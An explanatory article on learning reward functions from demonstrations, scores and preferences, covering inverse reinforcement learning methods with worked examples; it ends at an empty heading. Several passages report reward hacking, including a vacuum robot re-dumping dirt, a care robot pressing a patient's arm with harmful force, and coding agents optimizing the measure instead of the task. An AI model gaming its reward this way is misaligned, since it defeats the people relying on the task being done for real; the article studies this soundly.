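# Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations and from Scores, Compared with Learning Rewards from Human Preferences

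## What does it mean to learn a reward function from people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. In chess the rule is easy to state: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Most tasks that people care about have no such rule, so researchers have looked for ways to infer one from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone doing the task. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) infers one from scores that a judge gives to whole attempts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, usually infers one from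 people's choices between two attempts. In each case, the agent then trains on the inferred reward as if a designer had written it.

### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that the reward for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg has to be a function of the robot's sensors. No sensor measures whether an egg is scrambled, so designers reward something they can measure, which differs from the goal. In an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

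Driving is a harder case, because so many things matter at once. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it as their example of a task whose trade-offs are difficult to write down, and a later audit supports this. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. Their simplest test compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave more reward to the trip that ended in a crash.

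The two that passed were still very tolerant of collisions. Knox and colleagues worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function favoured leaving it parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard.)

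A lenient crash penalty may help early in training, when a program that cannot yet drive crashes constantly and a realistic penalty might teach it only to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that a designer can start with a more competent policy or raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. Their answer seems right in principle, because how bad a crash is does not depend on how well the car currently drives.

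Much of the trouble comes from trial and error. Researchers from eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the numbers until the trained car behaved acceptably. A reward tuned this way fits the situations in which it was tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers have particular training scenarios in mind, and the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour on terrain they never considered, such as lava.

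Language models now write reward functions too, and theirs usually beat the human-written ones, but the process is still trial and error, only faster. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compared several such systems, and two of the researchers rated videos of the resulting behaviour. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and both raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers could earn a comparable reward with hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place. Two raters is a very small panel, but a larger one isn't needed to tell that hopping backwards isn't walking. A simulated care robot that did well by the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over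 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

How often agents optimize the measure instead of doing the task depends a good deal on the setting. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering jobs, agents running on fourteen recent models did so in 38 of 2,912 trials.

### States, actions and returns

All of these methods describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment. For a courier crossing a town, it is where the courier is standing and whether the parcel is still in the bag. An *action*, a, is a move the courier can make from there. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the courier got there. A reward function r and a discount factor γ complete the MDP.

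A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, either outright or with probabilities. Someone who follows a policy from a starting point produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The *return* of a trajectory h is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G(h) = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

The *discount* γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a small incentive to finish sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at the next step. If the task has a known end, γ can be 1, and the return is then a plain sum of the rewards. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the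 rewards are available and the goal is to find such a policy, whereas in the inverse problem the goal is to find the reward from evidence about good behaviour.

Some restriction on the form of the reward makes that search manageable. A common one is to make it linear in features:

r(s) = θ · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of measured properties of the state, such as "this is mud" or "a parcel has just arrived", and θ is a list of weights, one per property. The dot means: multiply each property by its weight and add up the results. Because the weights stay the same at every step, they come outside the sum, and the return becomes

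G(h) = θ · μ(h), where μ(h) = φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …

The quantity μ(h) is the *feature sum* of the trajectory. El Asri and colleagues base their method on this identity, and much of IRL uses versions of it. It reduces a trajectory with thousands of steps to a few totals and the unknown reward to a few weights.

Somebody still has to choose the features. If passenger comfort is not among them, no setting of the weights can express it, and a car rewarded for progress may accelerate and brake harshly without penalty. Part of the design problem therefore remains, though it is smaller and perhaps more tractable. Christiano and colleagues avoid choosing features by having a neural network compute the reward from what the agent observes. Even then, a reward based on one moment at a time can be too narrow. In Murphy's example, an agent in the video game Minecraft is told to shear a sheep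 for its wool, but a single frame may not show whether it has done so. One remedy is to compute the reward from a sequence of recent frames.

### Where the inverse problem came from

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a short 1998 paper. An observer must find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment, including its body. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell was thinking of animals and people as well as machines, because models of their behaviour are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the first algorithms. Control theorists study a closely related problem called inverse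 optimal control. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treat the two names as synonyms, whereas Arora and Doshi reserve "inverse optimal control" for learning the mapping from states to actions.

That mapping is the policy. Russell argued for learning the reward instead of copying the policy directly, because rewards transfer better to new situations. If the courier's usual bridge closes, a record of past turns is of little use, but "deliver the parcel and keep out of the mud" still applies. Economists had independently reached much the same view. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces a parallel literature, going back to the 1970s and 1980s, that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time in order to predict what they would do under policies with no close precedent.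 Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars heavily, so its records alone provide little evidence of what a much lower tax would do, but a model of what car owners value allows a forecast.

### Doing, marking and choosing

A *demonstration* asks a person to do the task. Sometimes this takes no extra effort, because people are already doing it. Rawat and Rust describe how IRL was applied to 110 million Google Maps trips, the largest published application they know of, to infer from travellers' routes how they traded off distance, traffic, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. In other settings, demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and some algorithms also need examples of poor or random behaviour, which people find hard to produce on purpose. Christiano and colleagues add that demonstration is barely possible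 for a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. A person may recognise when such a robot does a good backflip but not know how to control it to do one.

A *score* is a mark that a person gives an attempt after seeing all of it. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel et al., 2016) describes this as changing the expert's role from demonstrator to judge. The judge need not be able to do the task, and the attempt need not be good, so a company could have someone rate old logs of its telephone dialogue system. El Asri and colleagues treat each mark as a noisy estimate of the attempt's return. They warn against giving the agent the mark as a reward for the final state, because two dialogues can end in the same state with similar marks after very different numbers of turns. Since the mark rates the whole trajectory, the method has to work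 out how much each step contributed to it.

"Score" here always means a mark given by a judge. In work on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, the word means the gradient of a log probability.

One difficulty with scoring is that people's standards drift as they go. Knox and colleagues observe that people struggle to score trajectories in a way consistent with utility theory, the formal account of rational preference. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interactive system that addresses this by showing the judge the most relevant of the trajectories already scored each time a new one comes up.

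In a *comparison*, a person only has to make a choice. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a rater watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or said they could not be compared. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The researchers turned these choices into a reward using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing a clip depends on how far its total reward exceeds the other's.

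Researchers disagree about whether scoring attempts or comparing them is less work. El Asri and colleagues argue for scoring because a judge who scores every attempt doesn't need to compare every pair. For 100 attempts, that means 100 scores instead of 4,950 comparisons. But it isn't necessary to collect every pair. Christiano and colleagues asked about only a selection, and found that comparing was easier for people in some domains. These counts also don't measure how much each judgment reveals about the reward, which is easier to examine with a small example.

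### A courier with three routes

In this invented example, a courier can take one of three routes. The features are steps on road, steps through mud, and parcels delivered. There is no discounting, so each feature sum is a plain count. The courier's true weights, which the learner cannot observe, are θ = (−1, −3, +10). Each road step subtracts 1 from the reward, each mud step subtracts 3, and each delivery adds 10.

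| Route | Road steps | Mud steps | Deliveries | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | −4 + 0 + 10 = 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 − 6 + 10 = 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 − 3 + 0 = −5 |

Route A delivers the parcel in four steps and Route B in three, but A is better because B's shortcut runs through mud. Route C also takes three steps but doesn't deliver the parcel.

Someone who watches the courier at work sees route A every day. A perfectly accurate judge scores routes A, B and C at 6, 3 and −5. A person who only chooses between pairs says that A beats B, that B beats C and, if asked, that A beats C. The same three weights, (−1, −3, +10), produce all of this evidence. A learner has to work out how much of the weights it can recover from each kind of evidence, and how wrong it would be if the courier were careless, the judge generous, or the person choosing in a hurry.

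## How can a reward be inferred from behaviour assumed to be optimal?

The first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning assume that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Each action the demonstrator took must therefore be at least as good as every alternative, and each of these comparisons constrains the unknown reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell derived the complete set of constraints for a finite-state MDP and suggested a way to choose one reward from the many that satisfy them.

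### The condition for optimality

Suppose the learner knows which action the demonstrator takes in every state, and also where every available action leads. It lacks only the reward r, a list with one number for each state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition in a few lines. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, with a row for each present state and a column for each possible next state. The *value* of a state is the return the demonstrator can expect from there on. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of the next one:

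V = r + γP₁V, and so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Now let the demonstrator take some other action, a, for a single step and then go back to the usual policy. The reward in the present state is the same either way, so all that matters is where the step leads. The usual action is at least as good if P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

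(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

The policy is optimal under r if and only if all of these inequalities hold. Checking single-step departures from the policy is enough, because if a longer departure increased the expected return, some single-step departure would too.

For example, suppose a world has two states, road and mud, and a courier who chooses where to stand at each step always chooses the road. The formula then reduces to r(road) ≥ r(mud). The rewards (r(road), r(mud)) = (−1, −3) satisfy this inequality, but so do (100, 0) and (0, 0).

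An all-zero reward satisfies the condition whatever the demonstrator does, because both sides of every inequality are zero. A reward of 5 in every state also satisfies the condition, because every route earns the courier the same reward. Every policy is optimal under either reward, so neither is useful for training an agent.

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the constraints geometrically. Each inequality divides the space of possible rewards in half through the origin and rules out one side. In the favourable case, infinitely many rewards remain, even when multiples of the same reward are counted as one, and some of them make the demonstrator's action strictly the best. At the other extreme, the paper describes demonstrations that fit only the zero reward. Strictly, constant rewards also fit, but they are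 no more informative.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a snake on a 48 × 48 grid chases food that reappears at a random square each time the snake eats it. The snake may turn left at a given square on one chase and right on the next, and no fixed reward explains both. Fitting one reward to such behaviour, as if it came from a single policy, tends to give an all-zero reward. Zhu and colleagues instead split the record each time the food moves and fit a separate reward to each piece, though in their demonstration they supplied the split points themselves.

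The condition also depends on the transition probabilities, which a learner may have to estimate. Komanduru and Honorio prove that for n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities, as long as some reward makes the demonstrator's actions best by a fixed margin. If rewards can at best make those actions tie with others, no finite number of samples guarantees success, because even the smallest estimation error can break the tie.

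### Picking the reward with the widest margin

To rule out the zero reward, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by the most, summed over all states. They also penalised large rewards:

maximise Σₛ [value of the shown action in s − value of the best other action in s] − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and the magnitude of each entry is capped. Without the cap, scaling up the rewards would increase the margin without limit. The penalty, weighted by an adjustable λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that simpler explanations are better. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

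In the two-state world with a cap of 1, the solution is +1 for road and −1 for mud when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2, because the penalty then outweighs the margin. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has such a threshold and suggest setting λ just below it. They tested the program on a 16 × 16 grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same direction, and a random reward would be near 0), and the best policies under the two rewards agreed in 94% of states. The other 6% are probably ties, since the condition allows more than one action to be best. The computation took 1.65 seconds.

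That is a good result for such a simple method, but the demonstrator's behaviour gives no evidence for preferring a wide margin, which Ng and Russell themselves called a heuristic. Later researchers have chosen differently. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, replaces the margin with a probabilistic principle. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, Metelli and colleagues recast the problem in 2021 as finding all the rewards compatible with the behaviour and postponing the choice among them.

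### What the courier's choice reveals

The courier from the earlier example shows how much the preference can matter. Write r, m and d for the unknown weights on road steps, mud steps and deliveries. Route A has the feature sum (4, 0, 1), B has (1, 2, 1) and C has (2, 1, 0). If the courier takes A and is never wrong, A's return must be at least as high as each of the others:

- A over B: 4r + d ≥ r + 2m + d, which simplifies to 3r ≥ 2m
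- A over C: 4r + d ≥ 2r + m, which simplifies to 2r + d ≥ m

The true weights (−1, −3, +10) satisfy both inequalities. So do (−1, −3, 0), which give the three routes returns of −4, −7 and −5. A reward with no weight on delivery therefore also explains the choice, even though the courier's purpose is to deliver parcels. The delivery term cancels out of the first inequality because A and B both deliver. It remains in the second, but the mud on route C is enough to explain why the courier avoided that route.

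Choosing the reward with the widest margin doesn't help here. If one treats the choice of route as a single decision and caps each weight at 10, the reward that puts A furthest ahead of the next-best route is (+10, −10, +10). This gives the courier a positive reward for every step on the road, although the true reward for each step is negative. With a penalty λ between 1 and 2, the result is simpler but worse, giving +10 for road steps and 0 for everything else. An agent free to wander would maximise this reward by walking up and down the road forever.

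Evidence about other options would help more. Suppose the learner also sees that the courier could have stayed at home, for a return of zero, and didn't. Then 4r + d ≥ 0, so if each road step has a reward of −1, a delivery must be worth at least 4. If the courier also rejected a longer route with six road steps and the same delivery, then r cannot be positive. How much a demonstration reveals depends on what else the demonstrator could have done, and on whether the learner knows it. The zero reward still passes all four tests.

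### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng showed how to avoid the ambiguity when the main goal is a good policy, a problem they called apprenticeship learning. Their method starts from the *feature expectations* of a policy π, written μ(π), which are the feature sums it produces on average. Since the reward is linear in the features, with weights θ, the expected return of a policy is θ · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return for any θ.

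The argument still works when the match is only approximate. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. Then for any weights of length at most 1,

|θ · μ(π) − θ · μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under the true reward, the learner's return differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε, even though the learner never finds out what that reward is. This holds even if the demonstrator isn't optimal, so a learner that matches a careless courier will do about as well as that courier.

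To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms. The simpler one is the projection algorithm:

1. Start with any policy, compute its feature expectations, and call this point μ̄.
2. Set the weights to θ = μ_E − μ̄. Features that the demonstrator accumulates more of get positive weights, and those the demonstrator accumulates less of get negative ones.
3. If the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is at most ε, stop.
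4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward θ · φ(s), and compute its feature expectations.
5. Draw the line from μ̄ through the new point, move μ̄ to the place on it nearest μ_E, and return to step 2.

The other version, called max-margin, replaces steps 2 and 5 with a search for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. This search is close to Ng and Russell's idea, but it needs a quadratic program instead of a linear one. On test grids, the two versions converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly faster.

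The point μ̄ may lie between the feature expectations of several policies. The agent can reach it by picking one of those policies at random at the start of each attempt and following it throughout. Alternatively, a person can inspect the policies and choose one.

If the algorithm starts from route C in the courier example, the weights are A's feature sum minus C's, (2, −1, 1). Under these weights, routes A, B and C have returns of 9, 1 and 3, so the best policy is to take route A, and the algorithm stops. It has reproduced the courier's behaviour exactly, but with a reward that gives walking a positive weight. Starting from route B gives the weights (3, −2, 0), which also lead to route A but place no value on delivery. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

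Their guarantee on the number of demonstrations depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which is a large advantage when there are many states. But the guarantee is very cautious. With 15 features, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% confidence. In their driving experiment, which also had 15 features, one demonstration was enough to produce recognisable behaviour.

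That experiment used a simulated highway on which the learner's car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. The car could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each style, and a person chose one of the resulting policies.

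| Style shown | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
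| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The policies were recognisable imitations in all five cases. The collision weights also make sense, including the near-zero weight for the driver who was indifferent to collisions. Other weights reflect the drivers' preferences less clearly. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the two lanes received almost identical weights (0.0078 and 0.0077). The fourth driver spent 71% of the time off the road and 29% in the right lane, yet the weights for these were also nearly equal. A person selected each policy by eye, with no true reward to measure it against, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can capture a driving style than that it does so reliably.

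### Avoiding the repeated planning

Step 4 takes the most computation because each pass through the loop requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for a reward that the algorithm is about to discard. Arora and Doshi note that this step dominates the running time of IRL methods in general, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe each state.

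Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, removed the loop. Their method, SCIRL, trains a classifier on the demonstrations, with each state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label. It scores each action by θ · μ_E(s, a), whereas an ordinary classifier would use features of the present state. Here μ_E(s, a) is the expected sum of features after taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator's policy. The method then fits the weights θ so that the demonstrator's action gets the highest score.

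If the reward has weights θ, that score is also the expected return of taking action a once and then going back to the demonstrator's policy. So if the demonstrator's action scores highest in every state, no single-step departure from the policy improves the return, which is Ng and Russell's condition again. The classifier learns the weights of a reward. The learner has to estimate μ_E(s, a) only once, because it doesn't depend on θ.

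Classification also avoids the zero reward. If θ is zero, all actions get the same score and the classifier picks one at random. With five actions it would be wrong 80% of the time, so training moves the weights away from zero.

The recordings don't show what would have followed the actions the demonstrator never took. Klein and colleagues therefore assumed that any other action merely delays the demonstrator's usual course by one step, so that its feature sum is γ times as large. This assumption is crude because it treats every alternative in a state as equally bad, so steering into a truck counts the same as braking a little early. The classifier then looks for weights that make the demonstrator's own feature sums as valuable as possible. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee for SCIRL doesn't cover this shortcut.

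SCIRL still worked on a driving simulator similar to Abbeel and Ng's, where the demonstrator followed a reward that favoured speed and punished collisions and leaving the road. With about a hundred recorded steps, SCIRL matched the projection algorithm, and both came close to the demonstrator. The projection algorithm used the simulator's exact transition probabilities and took about a hundred times as long. A plain classifier trained on 400 steps did worse than SCIRL trained on around ten. Researchers later used both SCIRL and the projection algorithm as baselines for learning from scores.

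### Why not just copy the actions?

A plain classifier of this kind is the obvious alternative to IRL. Known as behavioural cloning, it learns which action the demonstrator takes in each state and copies it, without needing a reward or planning. The usual argument against it, made by Russell, is that a reward still applies when circumstances change, as when the courier's bridge closes.

A copier also recovers poorly from its own mistakes. One wrong action can take it to states the demonstrator never visited, where it has little data to guide it and is likely to go wrong again. An agent that has a reward and knows how its actions work can instead plan a way back. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, prove a limit on how much a copier can lose. If it picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the demonstrator visits, and all rewards lie between −1 and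 1, the loss in expected return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 200, which is also the largest possible difference between any two policies, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Abbeel and Ng compared apprenticeship learning with copying the demonstrator's actions on a grid of 128 × 128 squares. They found that apprenticeship learning needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the demonstrator's performance. But the most literal copying method moved at random in any square not visited in the demonstrations, and the grid had many of these among its more than 16,000 squares. Two other copying methods used a single rule for each block of 256 squares, which was too coarse ever to match the demonstrator. A fairer test would give the copying method a reasonable way to generalise.

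Piot and colleagues tested directly whether estimating a reward is worthwhile. The theory gives only weak evidence that it isn't. The known upper limit on SCIRL's loss contains the same kind of term as the copier's, multiplied by a constant that can be large, plus a further term for errors in the estimated feature sums. The evidence is weak because both are only upper limits, and because SCIRL's applies to loss under the reward it has learned, whereas the copier's applies to loss under the true one.

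Their experiments favoured IRL more often than the theory did. They generated 100 random MDPs with 50 to 100 states each, and gave a classifier, SCIRL and a second IRL method a single demonstration of between 50 and 500 steps. When every combination of state and action had its own random reward, the classifier did better as the demonstration grew longer. When at most one combination in fifty carried a reward, the IRL methods did better than before and the classifier did worse. When the reward depended only on the state, as it does for the courier, IRL clearly did better than the classifier. Piot and colleagues suggest that when rewards are everywhere, a wrong action loses little because similar rewards will be available in the next state. When rewards are rare, a wrong action can lose the only one within reach, so planning ahead matters more.

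They then changed the transition probabilities after the demonstration, 50 times for each MDP. For comparison, they also tested the demonstrator's original policy unchanged, which is the best any copying method could achieve. With rewards everywhere, copying still did better. With sparse or state-only rewards, the IRL methods outperformed even this perfect copy once they had enough data. So a learned reward can transfer in practice, despite the ambiguity that the courier illustrates. The test was easy in two respects: the IRL methods could plan with full knowledge of the new probabilities, and the changes affected only how likely each next state was, never which states an action could reach, as closing a bridge would.

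## How do probabilistic and neural methods infer a reward from demonstrations?

Suppose the courier takes route A on nineteen days and route B on the twentieth. If every choice is optimal, as Ng and Russell's constraints require, the two routes must have the same return. Mud would then be only one and a half times as bad as road, when it is really three times as bad. It would make no difference that the courier took A far more often than B. Probabilistic methods allow for occasional mistakes and treat the frequency of each choice as evidence.

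### Maximum-entropy IRL

Abbeel and Ng's method looks for behaviour whose average feature sums match the demonstrator's, but many probability distributions over trajectories can produce the same averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the evidence, because any other would favour some trajectories without evidence for doing so.

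Write P(h) for the probability of trajectory h. The problem is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(h) log P(h), subject to two constraints: the average feature sums must equal the demonstrator's, μ_E, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, with a list θ for the features and a number c for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to P(h) to zero gives

−log P(h) − 1 + θ · μ(h) + c = 0, and so

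P(h) = exp(θ · μ(h)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · μ(h)) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers are reward weights, because θ · μ(h) is the return of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. With the courier's true weights, the three routes have returns of 6, 3 and −5, so under the model the courier takes A on 95.3% of days, B on 4.7%, and C about once in 63,000 days. In 20 trips, such a courier would typically take A nineteen times and B once.

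To learn the weights, the method looks for those that make the demonstrations most probable. The log probability of a trajectory is θ · μ(h) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature sum that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore

μ_E − Σ P(h) μ(h)

or observed feature sums minus expected ones. If the demonstrator accumulates more of a feature than the model predicts, the weight on that feature goes up. At the best weights the two are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. When actions have certain outcomes, the log probability has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

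### One gradient step for the courier

With starting weights of zero, all three routes have the same return, and the model gives each a probability of one third.

| | Road steps | Mud steps | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average over 20 days | 3.85 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Expected average under the model | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Gradient | 1.52 | −0.90 | 0.33 |

Adding the whole gradient to the weights gives A a probability of 98.4%, B 0.2% and C 1.4%. This step overshoots, because the courier took B on 5% of days. The next gradient is about (−0.12, 0.08, 0.01), which slightly lowers the road weight and the penalty on mud.

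The road weight is still positive, even though every road step is a drawback for the courier, because the gradient compares the courier with someone who picks one of the three routes at random. Road steps are typical of route A, so that person would take fewer of them on average than the courier does.

More data would not correct this. Adding (2, 3, −1) to any set of weights raises the return of all three routes by 7, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. The weights (1, 0, 9) therefore fit the courier's choices exactly as well as the true weights, (−1, −3, 10). With unlimited data from this courier, gradient steps starting from zero would converge to the weights (2, 1.5, 8.5), which reward walking through mud. As before, knowing that the courier could also have stayed at home would help.

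### Why the normalising constant is expensive

The courier has three routes, so Z(θ) has three terms. If the courier instead had four possible moves at each of 50 steps, Z(θ) would have about 10³⁰ terms. Z(θ) also changes whenever the weights change, so the learner must recompute or re-estimate it at every gradient step.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the trajectories by working backwards from the end of the task. Let Z(s) be the sum for trajectories that start in state s. If each action has a certain outcome, then

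Z(s) = exp(r(s)) × the sum of Z(s′) over the states s′ that the actions lead to

The probability of taking each action is its share of this sum. A second pass, forward from the starting state, computes the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the expected feature sums. This takes far less computation than listing trajectories, but it still requires many sweeps through the states for every gradient step and a model of where each action leads.

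The sum can also be infinite. A driver could circle a block any number of times before reaching the destination. If the penalty for each loop is too small, the terms for these ever-longer trips add up without limit, even though every trip has a negative return.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The features counted miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. For 7,403 trips held back from training, the model was given only the start and end, and its most likely route matched the driver's for 78.8% of the distance on average. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and a maximum-margin method gave 75.3%. The improvement is modest because the wish to arrive quickly already explains most of a taxi driver's route.

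### What changes when outcomes are random

In environments with random transitions, the 2008 method weights each trajectory by exp(return) times the probability of its transitions. This approximation treats random outcomes as if the agent partly chose them. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the safe trajectory has a weight of e, the successful shortcut has half that, and the failed shortcut has almost none. The model therefore predicts that a third of agents will take the shortcut and that practically all of them will reach the goal. A learner using this model could see agents avoid the shortcut out of ordinary caution and wrongly infer that they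 dislike something along it.

Ziebart later corrected this with maximum *causal* entropy IRL, which maximises only the randomness of the agent's actions, each conditioned on what the agent knows when it acts. In the words of *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this removes the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment itself. The model becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′) over possible next states

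V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q and V are called *soft* values because the second line is a smoothed version of taking the maximum. The average over outcomes now comes before the exponential, so the −100 counts in full. The shortcut has a Q of −49.5, compared with 1 for the safe path, so its probability falls to about 10⁻²². When outcomes are certain, the causal version is identical to the 2008 model, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. Researchers still build on the causal version. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to very large populations of interacting agents.

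Gleave and Toyer also show that choosing the most probable weights works without linear features. A neural network can compute the reward, and the gradient is the difference between how the network's output changes with its parameters on the demonstrator's trajectories and how it changes on the model's. The method no longer guarantees feature matching, but it still seems to work well in practice.

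### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every possible reward, whereas maximum-entropy IRL returns a single reward. It starts from a prior, which says how plausible each reward was before any demonstrations, and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward. For the courier, the data support (−1, −3, 10) and (1, 0, 9) equally, so a prior under which walking probably has a negative weight would favour the true weights. The spread of the resulting distribution also shows which weights remain uncertain. The method needs a great deal of computation, because judging each candidate reward involves planning with it. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs.

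Bayesian IRL usually models each action separately, with a probability that depends on the best return available after it. Ziebart and colleagues object that this distorts predictions about whole routes. In their example, three equally good routes join two places. One has its own exit from the first junction, while the other two share an exit and split later. Modelling each action separately gives these routes probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and different probabilities for the return journey. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route one third. Their objection is convincing if people compare whole routes before setting out, but a traveller who decides at each junction might well produce the uneven split.

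### Routes on Google Maps

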